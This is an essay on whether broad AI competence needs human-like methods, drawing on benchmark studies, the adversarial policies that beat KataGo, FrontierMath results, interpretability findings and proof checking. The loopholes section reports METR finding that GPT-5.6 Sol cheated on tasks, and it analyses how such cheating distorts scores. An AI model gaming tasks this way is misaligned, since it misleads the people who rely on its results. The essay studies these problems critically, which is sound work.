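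Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to ARC puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use the rule in five others:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge which of five examples follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

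The three commercial models answered 84–89% of the 400 public training puzzles correctly. The five models tested both answered correctly and passed all five other tasks on 21–58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks for more than 8% of the puzzles.

The researchers point out that much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that succeeded 85% of the time at each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. To test whether varying the use exposed more failures than repetition did, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Trying each of the five uses once revealed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying one use five times revealed a failure in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and repetition alone would have caught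 most of the failures. The model was often unreliable at tasks it had already shown it could do.

When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another task, its mistaken response agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This low rate is to be expected, because a correct program can seldom agree with a wrong answer. The models also worked on each task in a new session, without the program in front of them, so a mistake could be a slip rather than a second, conflicting idea of the rule. No human group tried the five tasks, and the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort.

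The broader test can still help someone choose a model, because it reveals differences that the ordinary score misses. Gemini and Claude had similar scores for ordinary answers, but Gemini passed all five tasks on a larger share of the public puzzles, by about 21 percentage points.

### Orbits without gravity, and a flaw in superhuman Go

Physics provides a clear test of whether a model that predicts well has found the underlying rule. According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The same law covers planets, moons and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to report the force on a planet,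 and used a program to search for simple formulas that described its answers.

The search produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's or made physical sense. This variation suggests that the network had pieced together rules that were each good enough for some of the orbits. A single unfamiliar formula that worked everywhere could have been a non-human way of doing physics, as rotating dials is a non-human way of adding.

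The researchers trained the network to predict positions, not forces, and a system can predict orbits well without representing force. This limits what the experiment shows about orbit prediction. But Newton's law is useful because it also applies to problems outside the training task, and the network had learned little that carried over even to a closely related question.

The most striking case involves KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs and far better than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) reports that a program trained only to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it at superhuman settings. The attacking program played poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it. It won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged, typically involving a large group of stones that formed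 a ring. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong human player learned to exploit the same flaw without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

This weakness had not shown up in ordinary games. Like other programs of its type, KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and such positions rarely arise between two players who share the same weakness. Its way of judging whether a group was safe worked very well in the games it encountered, but failed in a kind of position that a competent amateur can assess by following the stones round.

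The flaw was hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. Training on the failed cases had corrected the rule for those cases but had not replaced it.

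KataGo still has a real ability, since it beats professionals who don't know the trick. The comparison also favors people, because an attacker can play a fixed copy of a program millions of times in search of a weakness, whereas a human opponent would tire, refuse or learn from the first few defeats. Perhaps a similar search would find positions that fool every grandmaster. But the ability to notice that something has gone wrong and change one's play is part of dealing with new problems, and the fixed program lacks it.

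Konigsberg complains that when a model passes a medical licensing exam, people credit it with medical reasoning without investigating how it got the answers. The complaint is justified, but these studies found faults by testing more behaviour, using additional grids, different uses of a rule, a related question about force and an unusual opponent. None of them had to compare a machine's procedure with a person's to find those faults. Someone who thinks competence is enough can therefore accept all these results. The results count against treating a score as competence, and they give testers a reason to look at method, because knowing the rule a system relies on helps them guess where it will fail.

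### When the failure misleads

A model's failure on a test can be as misleading as its success. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. The researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, to give them similar preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. They had originally done worse because of how the comparison was set up.

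A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or surpass people on letter puzzles. If ABC changes to ABE, for example, MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. If the shuffled alphabet begins X, L, V, M, W, XLV should change to XLW. The models did much worse, while people coped. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy and depended on the familiar alphabet.

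Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting places in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly without a tool. They reported that a model that could write and run code did far better. On their account, the other models might have understood the analogy but failed because of the counting. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of places, but find this easier because they can glance back at the printed alphabet.

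The code supports the claim only if it leaves the analogy to the model. A program that only reports that W is two places after V does this, but one that solves the whole puzzle does not. If the help was of the first kind, Webb and colleagues have the stronger argument about analogy. But a model that cannot count along a new alphabet still has a weakness, even if counting is only an auxiliary factor in a test of analogy, because a claim to general intelligence covers both abilities. Lewis and Mitchell's result is therefore weak evidence about analogical reasoning and better evidence about how widely those models could apply it unaided. This obstacle is much smaller for current models, which can reason at length and use tools.

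The ConceptARC study contains a similar obstacle. When Beger and colleagues presented the puzzles as images, o3 answered 29% correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini answered 6% correctly and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misread the grid size, and sometimes identified the rule but could not apply it. Scoring only the answers overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images.

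KataGo, by contrast, was playing the game it was built for under its usual conditions. It had enough computation to beat any human, and it needed no instructions. The Go result is therefore stronger evidence of a missing ability than a low score on an unfamiliar test.

People take shortcuts too. In a well-known psychology question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although that would make the total $1.20. Subtracting one number from the other is a quick rule that usually works, but it fails with this wording. Some people who solved ConceptARC puzzles also gave a wrong rule with a right answer. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people shown the grids as numbers would use the numbers as the models did.

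Humans use shortcuts too, so using them does not by itself rule out general intelligence. The relevant questions are how much of a system's success depends on shortcuts, how easily ordinary changes to a task expose them, and whether the system can recover. Most people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can see their mistake when asked to check the total, because they also know how to add.

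### Loopholes, and what counts as a result

A boy whose parents tell him to clear his bedroom floor may pile everything on the bed. He has used a loophole, a way to satisfy the literal wording of a task without fulfilling its intent. A system that relies on a shortcut still attempts the task, but with a rule that will fail in some cases, whereas a loophole lets a system get credit without doing the task. The loophole may work reliably until someone closes it.

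METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that loopholes could greatly change a headline measurement. It rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

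To see how scoring can have such an effect, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 35 and cheats in 25.

| Treatment of the 25 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 out of 75, or 53% |
| Count them as successes | 65 out of 100, or 65% |

Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first treatment and within it under the other two. The choice of treatment can change the horizon much more than it changes the success rate. If the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length, a gap of 25 points between two treatments makes one horizon nearly six times as long as the other. For Sol, the highest estimate of the horizon is at least 24 times the lowest.

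More data would not settle the disagreement, because each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure suits an employer who wants to know how often the model will deliver honest work. But this may understate what the model could do, since a student who steals an exam paper might have passed without it. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets points, honestly or not. A better way to measure its competence is to close the loophole and run the task again, as researchers do with any suspected obstacle.

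This is a problem for the claim that results alone define intelligence, whatever the method. Legg and Hutter's formula remains consistent because it equates success with reward, so an agent that collects the full reward through a loophole has succeeded by definition. Finding the loophole may even have taken considerable ingenuity. But the score then measures skill at obtaining reward, and people who give a machine a task usually want something the reward was only meant to represent.

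To count only the intended results, testers must decide which results are genuine. They can't tell from the final score, because a cheating attempt and an honest one may earn the same mark, so they have to examine how the machine got there. A defender of the results-only view can reply that the task was badly written and should have said "by permitted means". That repairs the definition, since producing the work within the rules is still an outcome that can be described without mentioning how people think. In practice, though, nobody can list every forbidden means beforehand. Examiners don't try to do so for human candidates, because they can rely on a shared sense of what an exam is for. They can't assume that a machine shares it, so they have to check.

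The check concerns method, but it doesn't support requiring human-like methods, because it tests whether the model does the work within the rules. A model can pass by finishing a week's programming with a procedure no programmer would recognise, and it fails if it cheats, even in exactly the way a student would.

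## Whether broad competence depends on human-like ingredients

Even if the meaning of "general intelligence" does not include human-like methods, a machine may in practice need something people have before it can handle many kinds of problems. In the same way, the meaning of "marathon runner" does not mention a heart, yet nobody finishes a marathon without one. Critics of language models have proposed four main candidates for what a machine might need: a body, a model of the world, explicit symbols, and the ability to keep learning during use.

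Each proposal can mean that engineers must build the ingredient in, or only that a successful machine will have it, perhaps through learning. A machine that succeeds without the ingredient built in refutes the stronger claim, but may still have acquired it in training.

### What each ingredient is supposed to supply

AAAI (2025), a report on the future of research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes a chapter on the argument for giving AI systems bodies, written by a group led by Alan Mackworth. The group argues that a system that only reads text or watches video learns which things go together, while one that acts can find out what causes what. Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know, so they rarely mention, for example, that a wet plate is slippery.

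Melanie Mitchell takes a related view. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. If a body is necessary, machines that have learned mainly from text should reason badly about causes and act clumsily in unfamiliar surroundings. However, Mackworth's group calls a body essential for agents that operate in the real world, but not strictly necessary for learning what causes what.

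LeCun's candidate is a world model, a component that predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can compare plans before acting. A driver, for example, knows without trying it that steering off a cliff is a bad idea. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed training such a component to predict the future in outline, without unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

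He doubts that a program can get this ability from predicting the next fragment of text, and in talks in 2023 he argued that such programs must fail at long answers. Suppose each fragment has a small chance, e, of taking the answer off course for good. The probability that an answer of n fragments is right is then:

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 fragments is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

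The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, meaning rules with variables, such as "the copy of any x is x", which work for a new x as well as for familiar ones. In work published from 1998 onward, he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even numbers. A person would extend the rule to odd numbers at once. Given 1111, the networks tended to answer 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training.

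In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, Marcus said that current systems still often have trouble with things unlike those they were trained on. He also said that the mind has parts that work in different ways, so he favours hybrid systems over a single large network. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, more than 60% of respondents to AAAI's survey shared his support for symbolic methods, and thought that any system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

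The fourth ingredient is learning during use. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so whatever the model works out in one session is lost unless the surrounding software saves it. People, however, learn from their mistakes and get better at a job from week to week. If learning during use matters as much as its advocates think, models should do well at tasks that fit into one session and fall behind people on work that lasts for weeks.

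### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of the field. He argued that building in human ways of thinking helps at first but later holds progress back. Computing power gets only slightly cheaper over the few years of a typical project, so researchers gain most by adding what they know about the problem. Over a longer period it gets much cheaper, and general methods that can use much more computation overtake methods built on that knowledge. Sutton identified two such general methods, search and learning.

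His examples come from four fields. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, then abandoned them for networks that learned what to look for.

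Sutton chose these four wins for general methods to support his argument, and in each case engineers could tell fairly easily which program was better. They are strong evidence against building in knowledge for such tasks, but weaker evidence about abilities that are harder to score. The winning methods also had some built-in structure. Sutton notes that vision networks kept convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image. That idea owes something to studies of the visual system in cats.

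Sutton objected specifically to building in "how we think we think", which may differ from how we actually think. He wanted designers to supply only the means of discovering things, which leaves room for a machine to learn a world model or rules with variables by itself. He also favours learning from experience, which is one of the four ingredients.

This helps explain a later exchange that R&D World describes as a reversal. After language models succeeded, Sutton praised Marcus for his long campaign to point out their limitations. But Sutton had already ended his essay by calling for machines that can discover as we can, rather than ones that contain what we have discovered, and a model trained on human writing contains many of those discoveries. The two men can therefore agree about what is wrong with language models but disagree about the remedy, since Marcus wants more built-in structure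 and Sutton warned against it in his essay.

### Mathematics without a human design

Machines have recently made rapid progress on very hard mathematics, which gives one way to check the critics' predictions. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, began as 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and each can take an expert weeks. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

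| Model | Set of problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The last two figures come from OpenAI. The two sets are not quite comparable because Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But even if all the faulty problems had been impossible to get right, excluding them would have raised the first score only to about 8%.

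OpenAI also funded the test and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in the original scoring set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, so there was no sign of an unfair advantage.

These scores are evidence against LeCun's calculation. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model that could never recover from an error would rarely solve a hard problem. The calculation treats every error as permanent, but a model can reread a step and correct it. The scores do not refute his larger claim about world models, because mathematical problems seldom require a model of the physical world. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law also shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee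 a sound model.

The evidence on symbols depends on what counts as part of the system. Epoch's test lets a model write and run Python programs and supplies SymPy, a library that manipulates algebraic expressions by explicit rules. Marcus has argued that successes with such tools support him, because a network that uses a symbolic program is a hybrid. They do support the claim that symbols are useful, but the scores count against the claim that engineers must design symbolic reasoning into the core of the machine, because the network itself determines which program to write and what to do with the result. Running Python is also not a particularly human way to reason, so such a hybrid would depend on symbols for its success without being much like us.

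A near-perfect score on Tier 4 still leaves much of mathematics unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests systems on 68 unsolved problems chosen from those associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%). That result shows how far Astra still has to go, but it isn't evidence of a missing human ingredient, since human mathematicians had solved none of the 68. OpenAI also reports that Astra has helped with a well-known question about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and recently lowered that figure to 240. With Astra's help, it is now 186.

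Tasks that involve acting are more relevant to the argument for a body than mathematics, which doesn't test it. On these tasks, the prediction of clumsiness has partly failed. OpenAI reports that Astra earned a partial-credit score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer desktop tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Astra also worked through the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by experimenting. A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that a desktop and a grid of coloured cells are more orderly than a kitchen, but this limits the claim to physical work, which several definitions of AGI exclude. Most of AAAI's respondents on this topic would probably accept a weaker claim too. About three quarters agreed that embodiment is important for future research, but only 20% called robots essential to studying it. Only about a third of those surveyed chose to answer these questions, so the figures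 probably overstate general interest in embodiment.

### Research without a mark scheme

Open-ended research is a harder test in one respect, because there is no fixed answer to compare the result with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two conference papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

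The engineering went well, although nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one fault in the agent software. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

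The agents made poor decisions about what to investigate. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both began with ambitious ideas, dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and wrote up weaker findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that one agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found none that worked and concluded that none existed. The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

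Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been harder to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. Developers have since released stronger models than Opus 4.8, though its failures were not unique. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated nearly all of them on one of the questions. Most people could not write a paper for a leading AI conference in six days, or even six months, so failing to do so does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. The results are evidence, however, that skill at engineering and well-defined problems does not automatically bring good research judgment.

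None of the four ingredients clearly explains these failures. The agents ran their own experiments, so they were not limited to observing. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, which is early for a lack of long-term memory to be the cause. A lack of learning during use may partly explain the failures, since a good researcher who received ten rejections in a row would change more than the wording. But the project's contributors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or could not let go of an early belief.

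Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the gap may close without a new ingredient. The agents' own reviewing system never accepted a draft, so developers might be able to use its reviews as a training signal, as they use correct answers in mathematics. The researchers had only two bad papers to judge from, so they could not tell whether the system recognises good work or rejects everything.

Memory is an example of an ingredient that can take an unexpected form. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can now keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search its earlier sessions for details the notes left out. This is more like keeping a diary than learning from experience, because the network itself doesn't change. It is not yet clear whether this is enough for work that lasts months.

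### A forecast from March 2025

In a survey AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, about two thirds of them academics, according to The Decoder. The panel behind the survey pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

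Nobody can yet say whether this forecast was right. The respondents had no agreed definition of AGI, and today's systems are not just larger versions of those of early 2025, but also owe a good deal to tools, better harnesses and further training in reasoning. Someone who predicted that scaling alone would fall short can cite these additions as proof, while someone who disagreed can call them a continuation of the same approach.

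Some of the panel's reasons have held up better than others. Planning within a game or a proof has improved enormously, but the agents in the research experiment were still bad at planning a week. Continual learning still relies mostly on notes. A sceptic who predicted from these weaknesses that AI would have trouble with open-ended projects would so far have been right, but a prediction of failure at research-level mathematics would have been wrong within 18 months.

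### Whether abler systems become more like us inside

If broad competence requires something human-like, machines should develop it as they improve, even if nobody designed it into them. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways because they are all learning about the same reality. To compare vision models with language models, they used pictures with captions. For each captioned picture, they found which other pictures a vision model treated as most similar and which other captions a language model treated as most similar, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The experiment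 also didn't compare the models with people.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a more specific likeness to people in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised processors do most of the brain's work automatically, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it and the person can report it. For instance, someone can plan a meal while walking without thinking about her feet.

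The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity would alter the model's chances of producing each word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages of text. Averaging picks out activity that makes the model ready to mention a concept in general, rather than activity that leads to a word in one particular passage. They call this part of the model's activity the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

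The researchers had selected the J-space only for being reportable, but it also did other things that the theory expects of a workspace. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed much of the J-space, the model could still write and understand ordinary text but struggled with complex reasoning.

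Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard this as a landmark. They helped develop global workspace theory and so have an interest in its success, but they list substantial differences between the brain and the model. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and loops only by reading what it has already written. According to the theory, the human workspace has its own kind of neuron, whereas the J-space shares its units with the model's other processing. The J-space holds about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of the 25 overlap and may amount to about six ideas. The model also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past.

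Nobody built the workspace into Claude. Dehaene and Naccache think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. If so, other capable systems should develop one too. But Claude learned from text written by people, so it may instead have picked up a human division between reportable and automatic processing along with human vocabulary. Finding a similar structure in a capable system that had never learned from human data would support the first explanation.

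### When better means less human

Other comparisons suggest the opposite. For years, vision networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons in monkeys' brains respond to pictures. But in 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks became still more accurate, their predictions got worse for a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. The networks relied on different features of the pictures from those the neurons encoded. The researchers largely removed the trade-off by also training networks on which parts of a picture people find important. High accuracy was therefore compatible with a more human-like strategy, but did not produce one. In a 2025 review, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley and two colleagues found that networks' likeness to primate vision had levelled off or declined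 on three benchmarks.

Reading shows the same trend for a simpler reason. People slow down at words they do not expect, and researchers estimate how unexpected a word is from the probability a language model gives it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Oh and Schuler showed in 2023 that larger language models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people take to read it. They predicted reading times from surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. The reading-time predictions were particularly poor for names. A large model has seen so much text that it can often guess which name is coming, so it gives the name a low surprisal, while a human reader is still surprised and slows down.

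These findings conflict with the evidence for convergence less than they seem to, because the comparisons are at different levels of detail. Two systems can both keep a small store of reportable ideas and still differ in what surprises them. Claude, for example, has such a workspace but adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way. So far, researchers have found similarities in broad organisation and differences in the details, but they chose what to compare, and there is no agreed way to combine the results.

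### A model trained to behave like people

Engineers can also aim directly at human-like behaviour. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues described a model called Centaur in Nature and proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They built it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur could then predict the choices of people it had not trained on, including in some modified experiments, and its internal activity matched brain scans more closely than before the training.

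Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that none of this shows human-like mechanisms. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's output with a theory of human cognition because humans produce the same output. Centaur's match with human choices is unsurprising, since its developers trained it to match them. Many mechanisms could produce the same match, and brain scans could resemble a model's activity because both reflect the structure of the same task.

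They tested this on the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second screen but occasionally leads to the other option's screen, and either screen may give a reward. Suppose a player picks an option, lands on the less usual screen, and wins. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick the same option again. A player who has a model of how the screens are connected will switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to that screen. Real players show a mix of both patterns.

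In some comparisons, other language models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, even though they had no training on the task and were given only a description of its structure. Models without Centaur's training on human choices could also match the brain scans closely. These results weaken the case that this training gave Centaur something distinctively human. They do not show how any of the models make their predictions, so they cannot rule out that the others also have some human-like mechanism.

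A sharper test is to give the model a task on which the human mechanism would fail. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's memory for digits, it recalled as many as 256. A model with human-like short-term memory would have similar limits to ours, and someone who wanted only a capable machine would have no reason to build those limits in.

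## Checking a solution without understanding it

Suppose a machine became broadly competent by methods that no person shares or can follow. According to one argument, people could never recognise it as intelligent:

1. People credit a system with intelligence by judging its solutions to problems.
2. Nobody can judge a solution without understanding it.
3. If a system's methods are alien enough, nobody can understand its solutions.
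4. Therefore nobody could credit such a system with intelligence.

A machine might be intelligent without anyone being able to tell, so the conclusion is about what people could know rather than what intelligence is. But if the argument worked, people would have a practical reason to insist on human-like methods, because they could recognise intelligence only in machines that used them.

The third premise may be true of some solutions, but it is uncertain because grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples. The second premise is weaker because it confuses understanding a solution with understanding the problem. For example, a woman who orders a spare key has to know which door it should open, but she can test it in the lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it.

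### Certificates

Someone looking for two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime in order, and would succeed only at the twenty-third, 83. Someone given the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. The factors are a certificate, extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took.

Another solver might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This gives the same factors, 83 and 97, without trial division. In both cases, the checker confirms the answer with the same multiplication, which doesn't show how the solver found the factors. The same would be true if a machine had found them by a method nobody had thought of.

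With larger numbers, finding the factors takes vastly more work than checking them. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a tiny fraction of a second.

NP is a class of yes-or-no questions with this kind of certificate. Whenever the answer is "yes", a certificate exists that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 combinations to try, but anyone given a combination that works can check it by going through the list once.

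Membership of NP does not guarantee that anyone can find a certificate quickly. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams explains that P versus NP asks whether any polynomial-time method solves SAT. He adds that programs solve SAT problems all the time in practice, although nobody knows how to do much better than trying all the combinations in the worst case. Membership of NP also does not guarantee a short certificate for the answer "no". One good combination proves that the conditions can hold together, but a solver may have to rule out every combination to show that they cannot. A certificate need not explain anything, and many questions that people care about have no known certificate of this kind. For example, nobody knows a short proof that a particular opening move in chess is the best one.

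### Scores that need no insight

People can still measure how well a machine plays chess, because the rules determine who won. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo uses only results. In its common form, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. If D is 400, the formula gives 1 divided by 1.1, or about 0.91.

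| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

After each chess game, the Elo system raises the rating of a player who did better than expected and lowers the rating of one who did worse. Someone who doesn't understand chess could do the arithmetic. Over 100 games, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 points, for example with 91 wins and nine losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. This prediction holds just as well if spectators can't understand any of the winning moves.

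A program's rating depends on which opponents it played, as KataGo's defeats by a much weaker program showed. That is a reason to test against more varied opponents, which testers can do without understanding the program's moves.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Comparing treated and untreated patients can show that a drug works even if nobody knows how. Such comparisons require outcomes that observers can recognise, which some tasks do not provide.

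### Proofs too long to read

Mathematics looks like a harder case, because a proof is supposed to convince people by letting them follow the reasoning. Mathematicians faced this difficulty long before language models, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in any smallest counterexample. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that no smallest counterexample could contain any of these arrangements, which means that no counterexample exists.

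The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody had done that with the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that accepting the theorem meant changing what "proof" means and letting a kind of experiment into mathematics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

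Tymoczko's objection gives little reason to doubt the theorem, though he may be right about the traditional meaning of "proof". Unlike the Martians who trust Simon, mathematicians can repeat a calculation with a different program on a different machine. In the 1990s another team wrote a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked the whole argument, including the parts that Appel and Haken had written for human readers.

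In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of oranges, about 74%. His proof combined some 250 pages of text with about three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales led a project to write the entire proof in a form that a computer could check, which his team completed in 2014. This mechanical check confirmed a proof that experts had been unable to certify fully by trying to understand it.

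In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The first result has a short proof, a list of 7,824 colours that a program can check against every such triple. Proving the second required ruling out more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers' program ruled them out in large groups and produced a 200-terabyte proof, which another program checked.

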